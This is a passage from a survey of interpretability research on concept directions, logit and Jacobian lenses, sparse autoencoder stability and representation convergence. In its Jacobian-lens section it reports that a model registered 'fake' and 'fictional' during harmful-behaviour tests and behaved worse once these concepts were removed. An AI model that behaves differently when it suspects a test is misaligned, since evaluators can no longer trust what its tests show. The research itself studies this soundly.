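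The comparison between Nemotron and Gemini depends on the predictor. Nemotron is slightly ahead with the neural network but 0.10 behind with nearest neighbours. Its embeddings contain the emotional information, but words with similar ratings are less likely to be close together than in Gemini's. The nearest-neighbour result is more relevant for search, which uses only closeness, while the other two columns are more relevant for training an emotion classifier.

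Models that accept instructions received a prompt adapted to the task, and EmbeddingGemma, which has preset prompts, received the recommended one. Others, such as Sentence T5 XXL, don't support prompts. Some of the instruction-following models' advantage may therefore come from the prompt, and running them without it would show how much.

### A concept's direction at each layer

Researchers can also use labelled examples to follow a concept through a language model. James Henry, an independent researcher, did this in two linked preprints from 2026. *The Concept Allocation Zone* covers seven concepts, including negation, sentiment and credibility, in 35 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. *Geometric Evolution Maps* covers 17 concepts in 29 of these models, giving 493 model-concept pairs.

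Each concept has about 250 pairs of texts, one that expresses the concept and a similar one that doesn't. At each layer l, Henry takes the residual stream's vector for the last token of every text and computes the average for each group, m₊ with the concept and m₋ without it. Three quantities follow:

direction: u(l) = (m₊ − m₋) / ‖m₊ − m₋‖

separation: S(l) = ‖m₊ − m₋‖ / √(½(v₊ + v₋))

rotation: 1 − |u(l) · u(l−1)|

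where v₊ and v₋ are the total variances within the two groups. The separation is high if the groups' averages are far apart compared with the spread inside each group.

Suppose the averages at layer 5 are (0.9, 0.2) with the concept and (0.1, 0.2) without it, and both variances are 0.16. The direction is (1, 0) and the separation is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. At layer 6, the averages are (0.3, 1.0) and (0.3, 0.2), with the same variances. The separation is still 2, but the direction is now (0, 1), so the rotation is 1, the maximum. The concept is as easy to detect as before, but a detector using the layer 5 direction would miss it.

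The separation often has several peaks when plotted against depth. A Concept Allocation Zone is the stretch of layers around one peak, from the low point before it to the low point after it. Each concept has an average of 2.2 zones per model. Together the zones cover every layer, so belonging to a zone does not by itself distinguish one layer from another. Henry therefore scores each zone by the height of its peak, its width, and how far the activations at the peak vary along a single direction.

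A Geometric Evolution Map records the concept's direction at every layer of a zone. Henry treats the direction at the zone's last layer as settled and tests it at the next layer, which he calls the handoff layer. The handoff layer depends only on where the separation reaches its low point or where the model ends, although the first version of the preprint described a rotation threshold. Every concept's deepest zone runs to the final layer, so that layer is also the zone's handoff layer.

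### How far directions rotate, and whether they settle

The direction changes a lot between the first and last layers of a zone, with an average cosine of 0.285 between the two. To check that this isn't noise, Henry split the text pairs in half and estimated the direction from each half at the same layer. In seven models, the two estimates had an average cosine of 0.97.

Some of the difference may still be noise, because he made this check at the separation peak, where estimates are most reliable. The average also depends on the width of the zones. In 113 of the 493 combinations, a single zone covers the whole model, so the first layer is compared with the last. The largest rotation in a single step is less sensitive to zone width. It averages 0.38, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.62 between neighbouring layers. This rotation fits with the drifting feature directions that Lindsey and colleagues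 found with crosscoders, and supports Yao and colleagues' warning against reusing a direction at another layer.

The evidence that directions then settle is weaker. Where a zone ends before the final layer, the settled direction has an average cosine of 0.83 with the direction one layer later. Henry didn't measure whether it persists beyond that layer.

He did test whether the handoff layer is a good place to intervene. Removing a direction u from a vector h gives

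h′ = h − (h · u)u

He removed the concept's direction at the handoff layers and measured how much separation was left at the final layer. This worked better than removing it at the separation peaks in 341 of 493 cases (69%). But the handoff layers are deeper, so the model has fewer layers left to rebuild the concept. When he compared them with the same number of other layers at similar depths, removal at the handoff layers worked better in only 263 cases (53%), which is no better than chance. The results support reading a concept after its peak, but they don't support choosing a particular settling point.

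Removing the concept's direction at the handoff layer reduced the final separation by 66% on average, compared with 0.07% for a random direction. A random direction is a weak control, because in a space with thousands of dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to any concept's direction. The measure is also partly circular, as Henry acknowledges, because removing the difference between the two averages necessarily removes the separation at that layer. Only the effect on later layers is informative.

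Before the analysis, he had published seven predictions about the zones, and none was confirmed. One was that concepts would appear in a similar order in different models. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the models' median agreement with the overall order was 0.05. The median rises to 0.43 if a concept's main zone is the one with the highest separation peak instead of the highest score. Because the result depends so heavily on this choice, it doesn't establish whether models build concepts in the same order.

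### Gemma Scope and the limits of one research programme

A third preprint by Henry compares these directions with sparse autoencoder features from Gemma Scope. In Gemma 2 2B, the feature closest to a concept's direction at its separation peak had a cosine of 0.51 to 0.84 with it, depending on the concept. The closest of tens of thousands of random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would reach only about 0.1, so chance doesn't explain the match. However, the closest feature accounts for only 26% to 71% of the direction's squared length, so a labelled concept may correspond to several features.

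The comparison covers only Gemma 2 2B, a model whose directions are hard to estimate reliably. When Henry estimated them separately from two halves of the text pairs, the average cosine between the two estimates was only 0.76. He estimates that this model would need roughly 15 times as many pairs as GPT-2 for equally stable directions.

The three preprints share an author, software and much of their data, so they are not independent evidence for one another. For example, the third reports that handoff layers beat peaks in 69% of cases, but this figure comes from a subset of the same runs. Henry discloses this overlap, and in August 2026 he published second versions that withdrew several claims, including that the advantage of handoff layers depends on a model's type of attention and that zones in different models correspond by depth.

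The text pairs need checking too. Language models wrote them, and human raters found that the pairs for 3 of the 17 concepts often contrast opposites instead of the concept's presence and absence. For "moral valence", the texts meant to lack the concept are morally bad instead of neutral, so the resulting direction runs from bad to good and doesn't detect moral content in general. The two groups are still easy to separate, so a high separation score doesn't rule out this mistake.

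### What a successful classifier leaves open

Henry trained classifiers on 400 texts per concept in six models and tested them on 100 others. A randomly chosen text with the concept scored higher than one without it 99.8% of the time. Because the classifiers worked well at nearly every layer, their accuracy couldn't identify the layer where a concept matters most.

Even a perfect classifier shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Suppose a layer stores the language of a text along (0, 1), but all later layers read only the first coordinate. A classifier can identify the language from the second coordinate every time, yet changing that coordinate has no effect on the output. The classifier may also rely on something that correlates with the concept. If all the examples of deception are longer than the honest texts, a classifier can separate them by length without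 detecting deception.

This is why Lee and colleagues call for interventions. Henry summarises a small test from the third preprint. In 27 of 28 models, removing a concept's direction at one layer affected the next predicted token more than removing other directions did. But removing it at the separation peak had no more effect than removing it at a comparable layer elsewhere. So the layer where a concept is easiest to read may not be the layer where it most affects the model's predictions. The same caution applies to feature-flow graphs.

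A failed intervention doesn't prove that a concept is unused, either. In GPT-2, removing one concept direction lowered a classifier's score from 0.995 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. In Gemma 2 2B, the score stayed at about 0.95 because the information was spread over many directions, and the model could still have used any of the others.

### The model's vocabulary as a concept list

A language model already has a list of named directions. Its output matrix W_U has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and multiplying the final layer's vector by this matrix gives every token a score. In 2020, a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which applies the same matrix to earlier layers:

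logit lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

Here h_l is the activation at layer l, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is the token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. The method needs no examples, but it assumes every layer represents words along the same directions, and in early layers the readout is mostly meaningless.

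Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrected for the change in directions. If one changes the activation at layer l slightly, the final layer's vectors change too, both for the same token and for later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes these changes. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, averaged it over token positions and 1,000 texts:

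J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t, over all positions t and t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

Averaging removes effects specific to one text and leaves the activation's general tendency to make the model produce a word, now or later. If J_l were the identity matrix, the formula would reduce to the logit lens.

Suppose the final layer represents "law" at (1, 0) and "transport" at (0, 1), but layer 5 represents law at (0, 1). The layers in between rotate it to (1, 0). For a text about law, the logit lens at layer 5 returns "transport". The Jacobian lens returns "law", because J₅ turns (0, 1) into (1, 0).

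In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readout is noisy and hard to interpret in roughly the first third of the layers. In the middle layers, it often lists concepts that are in neither the prompt nor the answer, and in the last few layers, it switches to the next token. When the researchers asked the model to count to five and "introspect deeply", for example, the middle layers gave "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness", although the model wrote only the numbers. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, also place these concepts in a band of intermediate layers, but they are commenting on the same results rather than new ones.

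Gurnee and colleagues also changed the activations, which classifier studies usually don't do. In one intervention, they measured how much of an activation lay along the directions for two words, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest unchanged. In the example, this would turn "law" into "transport". If the model's answer changes accordingly, later layers must be using those directions.

They also suppressed what they call the J-space, the part of an activation that a few of these word directions can account for. The model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it did poorly at more complex reasoning. This is better evidence that the model uses these directions than a readout alone. Fluency doesn't fully rule out general damage, though, because complex reasoning may be easier to disrupt.

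Interventions on specific concepts had more specific effects. The readout sometimes included "fake" and "fictional" when the model was being tested for harmful behaviour, and removing these concepts could bring out behaviour it had not otherwise shown. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the readout. Removing those concepts largely reversed the improvement.

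Researchers can also use the Jacobian lens to compare two versions of a model. After Anthropic trained a base model to act as an assistant, reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appeared while the model was still reading the user's message. Both versions have the same vocabulary, so nobody had to match features or write labels. A comparison of models from different families is limited to the tokens they share.

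The vocabulary covers a limited set of concepts, and the basic lens has no entry for a concept that takes more than one token to write. Gurnee and colleagues also report that most of the model's features lie outside the J-space, so a concept missing from the readout may still be in the activation. Researchers can run independent checks on open models. Neuronpedia hosts readouts for these models, and *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, works through a small example on one. Embedding models usually have no output vocabulary, so comparing them still requires labelled examples or a dictionary.

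## 2025 to 2026: tests of whether learned features are stable and real

When researchers compare two models through dictionaries, some of the differences they find come from the dictionaries. Even two dictionaries trained on the same model differ, so researchers have to account for this variation before drawing conclusions about the models.

### The same model with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which determines their starting weights. They trained TopK dictionaries of 32,768 features on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then paired the features of two dictionaries one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same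 partner, each time with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

The dictionaries shared only 42% of their features. Dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Training more dictionaries slowly increased the share of features with a match. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some features without a counterpart are easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Its assigned match in another run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to short groups of characters inside longer, often non-English words.

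The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose used larger dictionaries or a larger K, and rose when they trained for longer. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* measures this effect on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 features per dictionary. It calls a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs have a feature with a similar decoder direction (cosine of at least 0.7), and unstable if at most 5% do.

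| Sparsity rule | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU (one threshold per feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The L1 dictionary is the most reproducible but explains the least variance. Peng and colleagues' work on Gemini suggests comparing models using large dictionaries and a large K. A larger K seems to reduce splitting, but in these results, larger dictionaries and a larger K both make features less likely to recur.

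In the main TopK setting, with 64 active features, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. This figure is not directly comparable to Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because they also required the encoder weights to agree and studied a different model. Since the percentage of shared features depends on the matching rule, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a looser and a stricter score.

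The features a dictionary learns also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, only 2% of the features strictly matched the reference, and with 50 million, 29% did. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with these smaller amounts of data, so good reconstruction doesn't show that the features have stabilized.

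### What a baseline changes

A low match rate between two models' dictionaries is weak evidence that the models differ if dictionaries trained on the same model from different seeds match about as poorly. Suppose a dictionary for model A has 10,000 features, of which 40% match features in model B's dictionary and 45% match features in a second dictionary for A, trained from another seed. Then 6,000 features have no match in B, but 5,500 have no match even in A's second dictionary. Differences between the models account for at most the remaining 500, and if match rates for other pairs of seeds range from 39% to 50%, seed variation could explain those too.

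They also haven't been shown to be the same, because the comparison gives no information about the 55% of features that don't recur within A. A better design is to train several dictionaries for each model, keep the features that recur, and check which of them have no match in any of the other model's dictionaries. The baseline also needs the same dictionary size, K, training data and matching rule as the main comparison. Both comparisons should match features by their activity, since cosines can't match features between separate models.

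A shared seed can also create false agreement between layers. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. They think the positive results of SAE Match, which paired features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, probably depend on this. A feature that training barely moves from its starting direction would appear to persist from layer to layer. Repeating the match with a different seed for each layer would show how large the effect is.

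### Unstable features and shared subspaces

Unstable features seem to matter less to the model. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tests this by setting features to zero and passing the reconstruction to GPT-2's later layers. The test removes four times as many unstable features as stable ones because unstable features are active less often. Removing the unstable features still barely affects reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, while removing the stable ones harms both much more. Unstable features also tend to respond to spelling. The word "substring" appears in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for stable features.

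Individual unstable features rarely recur, but together they span much the same space in every run, so they aren't random noise. An experiment with artificial data shows how this can happen, using 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the directions in a single plane. The dictionaries recover the other 80 almost every time, while features for the 20 recur only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions describe a plane equally well, and the seed determines which set the SAE finds. The same could happen with the days of the week, which some language models place around a circle. Two dictionaries might both capture the circle without sharing any features.

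As training increases from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features in the main setting falls at first and then levels off at about 8%.

### Splitting, absorption and dictionary size

Even two perfectly reproducible dictionaries can contain different features if they differ in size. One reason is feature splitting. For example, a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split in a larger dictionary into separate features for its letters, its digits and base64 that encodes ordinary text.

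Absorption is harder to notice. A dictionary may have one feature for words that start with L and another for "lion", but the first doesn't activate on "lion". Suppose "starts with L" lies along (1, 0) and the rest of the meaning of "lion" along (0, 1), so the word's vector is (1, 1). Features with these two directions must both be active to rebuild it. If the "lion" feature points along (1, 1) instead, it can rebuild the vector alone, and training for sparsity favours that solution. The vector still contains "starts with L", but someone reading the active features would conclude that it doesn't.

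*A is for Absorption* (2024) examines first-letter features in Gemma Scope. To detect splitting, it trains a classifier on the best single feature for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. The score for L jumps when the second feature is added, which suggests that the dictionary has split the concept, while the score for N hardly changes. Absorption was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption explains the disagreement they found between seeds, because absorption decreases with more active features while the disagreement increases.

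Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that no dictionary size gives a canonical set of features, which they define as one that is unique, complete and atomic. A set is atomic if none of its features breaks down into simpler ones.

To test completeness, they took features from a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 features and added them one at a time to a dictionary of 768. Features that resembled an existing one (a cosine above 0.7) tended to make reconstruction worse, because the same information was then counted twice. The other 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", tended to improve it, so the smaller dictionary had missed some information altogether. But chance in training may account for some of the 657. Adding unmatched features from a second dictionary of 768 would show how many.

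To test whether features can be broken down further, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It approximated each direction using about four of its 2,304 "meta-features". The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the descriptions of a feature's meta-features, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. The meta-features explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the decompositions are incomplete.

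Counts of shared concepts therefore depend on dictionary size. Leask and colleagues imagine a model that encodes three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, such as "blue" and "square", while a larger one can have nine, such as "blue square", and needs only one active feature per object. Suppose two models encode these objects identically. They share six features if both dictionaries are small and nine if both are large. If one dictionary is small and the other large, they share none at a correlation threshold of 0.7. When all combinations are equally common, "blue" is active on a third of the objects and "blue square" on a ninth, so the correlation between them is 0.5.

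### One noun, two sets of features

The features active on a word can also change when its meaning hardly does. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". If features work like a list of properties, the second sentence should add features for "yellow" and keep those for "shovel". The researchers looked only at the features active on the noun and calculated

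share lost = features active without the adjective but inactive with it / features active without it

If "shovel" has 50 active features on its own and 20 of them are inactive after "yellow", the share lost is 40%. Across 200 series of phrases with up to five adjectives each, the loss was typically 20% to 60%. It grew with the number of adjectives and often with depth. Most of the detailed results come from Gemma 3 270M, but the pattern was similar in models with up to 27 billion parameters.

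Bolik and colleagues then looked for the lost features at earlier layers, using the same dictionary throughout. In the middle layers, about 60% of them had been active earlier in the network, usually on the noun itself. At the layer where these features went missing, around 80% had raw scores on the noun close to zero rather than strongly negative. The model therefore doesn't seem to be suppressing them. Absorption is a poor explanation too, because dictionaries designed to reduce it showed much the same losses. (The test would be unfair to TopK dictionaries, where each new active feature has to displace an old one.)

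An adjective also moves the noun to a later position and adds another word for attention to draw on. Comparing "This is a shovel" with "Here is a shovel" would show how much of the loss comes from changing the context without changing the object. Until that comparison is made, the results are a reason to avoid tracing a concept through layers with a single phrase, as in the CES trace of "Government", because a feature that vanishes at layer 12 might still be active there in a slightly different sentence.

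### Tests with known answers

In ordinary text, nobody knows which concepts a dictionary should find. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences from a grammar, each with known labels for voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They then used linear probes and several kinds of SAE to look for these concepts in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

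They found the feature that correlated best with each concept and averaged the correlations. Probes, which learn from labels, did much better than SAEs, as expected. Most SAE features responded to only one of the concepts, but each concept was spread over many features. A classifier generally needed about 10 of them to reach full accuracy. A researcher who compares only the best "past tense" feature in two models would therefore miss much of how each model encodes tense.

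The researchers also used the grammar to make concepts occur together, for instance by making most science sentences positive. Probes worked well until the correlation between two concepts passed 0.5. An SAE trained on the differences between pairs of sentences worked well even when the concepts were perfectly correlated.

The steering results were less encouraging. Mueller and colleagues strengthened the best feature for one concept and used probes at the final layer to measure the effect on all the concepts. Their selectivity score is

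selectivity = effect on the intended concept / sum of the effects on the other concepts

For ordinary ReLU SAEs on Gemma, the ratio of the intended effect to the total side effects averaged 0.25 to 0.29, so the side effects together were about four times as large. They were spread over seven to nine other values, such as "passive" or "fantasy", so a typical side effect was about half as large as the intended effect. TopK SAEs did better, at 0.45 to 0.67. The researchers set each feature to five times its highest natural strength, which may have made the side effects worse. But the effects of steering two features at once were almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interactions between features don't explain the side effects.

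A model with random weights is another test with a known answer, because it has learned nothing. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* cites Heap and colleagues' 2025 finding that SAEs trained on such transformers still produce features with plausible labels. Even a random network gives different words different vectors, so a dictionary can find a feature for "lion" that reflects the structure of the text rather than anything the network has learned to compute.

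The paper repeats the test with GPT-2 and finds that labels for the random model's features can also score highly. Stability distinguishes the two models much better than label scores do. The trained GPT-2 has a large share of stable features over a wide range of cosine thresholds, while most of these stable features disappear in the random model. So when someone traces a concept through the layers, finding a readable feature at layer 6 is weak evidence that the model learned to compute the concept there. Running the same analysis on an untrained copy would show which features come from the text alone.

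### Remedies and their limits

One way to make features more reproducible is to restrict their directions. Fel and colleagues did this for large vision models in 2025 with archetypal SAEs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* describes these SAEs as anchoring the dictionary's directions to reference points derived from the data. Two runs with the same anchors have less room to learn different directions. Stability alone is not enough, though, because a fixed list of random directions would be perfectly stable, and so would an ordinary SAE that always started from the same seed.

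Another remedy is to train many dictionaries and combine them. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* pools the features from several runs, removes near-duplicates and builds a new dictionary of the usual size from those that recur most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary explains nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and does about as well on a standard set of tests. The method requires several training runs and discards rare features, which may include the differences that a comparison is meant to find.

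Joint training removes the need to match separate dictionaries, but the features in a joint dictionary may still depend on the random seed. SharedSAE's reconstruction hardly changed between seeds, but its features may have, since Ghosh and colleagues' results show that dictionaries can reconstruct equally well with different features. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoders, the feature for American exceptionalism appeared in only two of three runs. Crosscoders can also make a shared concept look exclusive to one model, and that error may well recur with every seed.

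Interventions can show that a feature affects a model's behavior, but they can't establish which dictionary is right. If removing a copyright feature stops a model's refusals, that result holds even if other dictionaries divide the space differently. Ghosh and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on far less data than the reference dictionary often did about as well on several intervention tests, and sometimes better, even though few of their features matched the reference.

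### Do models converge?

The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 and which motivated GB-SAE, predicts that models will become more alike as they grow and train on more data, whether they learn from text, images or sound.

Their main evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia images with their captions. For each pair, they found the 10 nearest images in a vision model and the 10 nearest captions in a language model. The score is the share of these neighbours that match, so 3 matches out of 10 would give 0.3. More capable language models had higher scores.

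In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that such a small collection can reveal only coarse agreement. Among 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. Among millions, it may be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make for the language model. When the researchers searched 15 million pairs, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind, used as a baseline, still scored 0.35 to 0.62. The agreement between text and images persisted if the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1% of its size, so both models group the world into similar broad categories.

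Koepke and colleagues also tested whether newer language models continue the upward trend. The models' agreement with the vision model levels off when measured against reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, but the trend partly continues against two older benchmarks that Huh and colleagues had used.

Richer captions closed only some of the gap. With detailed captions for ImageNet photos, agreement between text and image models stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. By CKA, it reached 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models, but by RSA, which compares the full ranking of distances, it reached only 51–58%. The researchers conclude that text and image models share coarse structure but arrange the details differently. Their results within single ImageNet classes fit this conclusion less well. Only details distinguish the photos there, yet agreement by RSA reached 77–85% of the level for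 vision models, a higher share than for the whole collection.

Other papers defend more of the hypothesis. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that newer language models do continue the trend if the captions are clean and informative enough. But it agrees that text and image models remain much less alike than two models of the same kind.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) presents a theorem about models that learn by predicting one view's embedding from another's. If images and texts show the same world, and the training pairs in each relate the same states of it, the two models' representations should be identical up to a rotation. A small text model trained this way on texts from 50 million web images scored 0.125 on Huh and colleagues' benchmark, about the same as language models roughly 100 to 200 times its size.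 The theorem gives reason to expect convergence under ideal conditions, but captions leave out much of what a photo shows. Koepke and colleagues criticise the benchmark as too coarse, and the score doesn't answer that objection.
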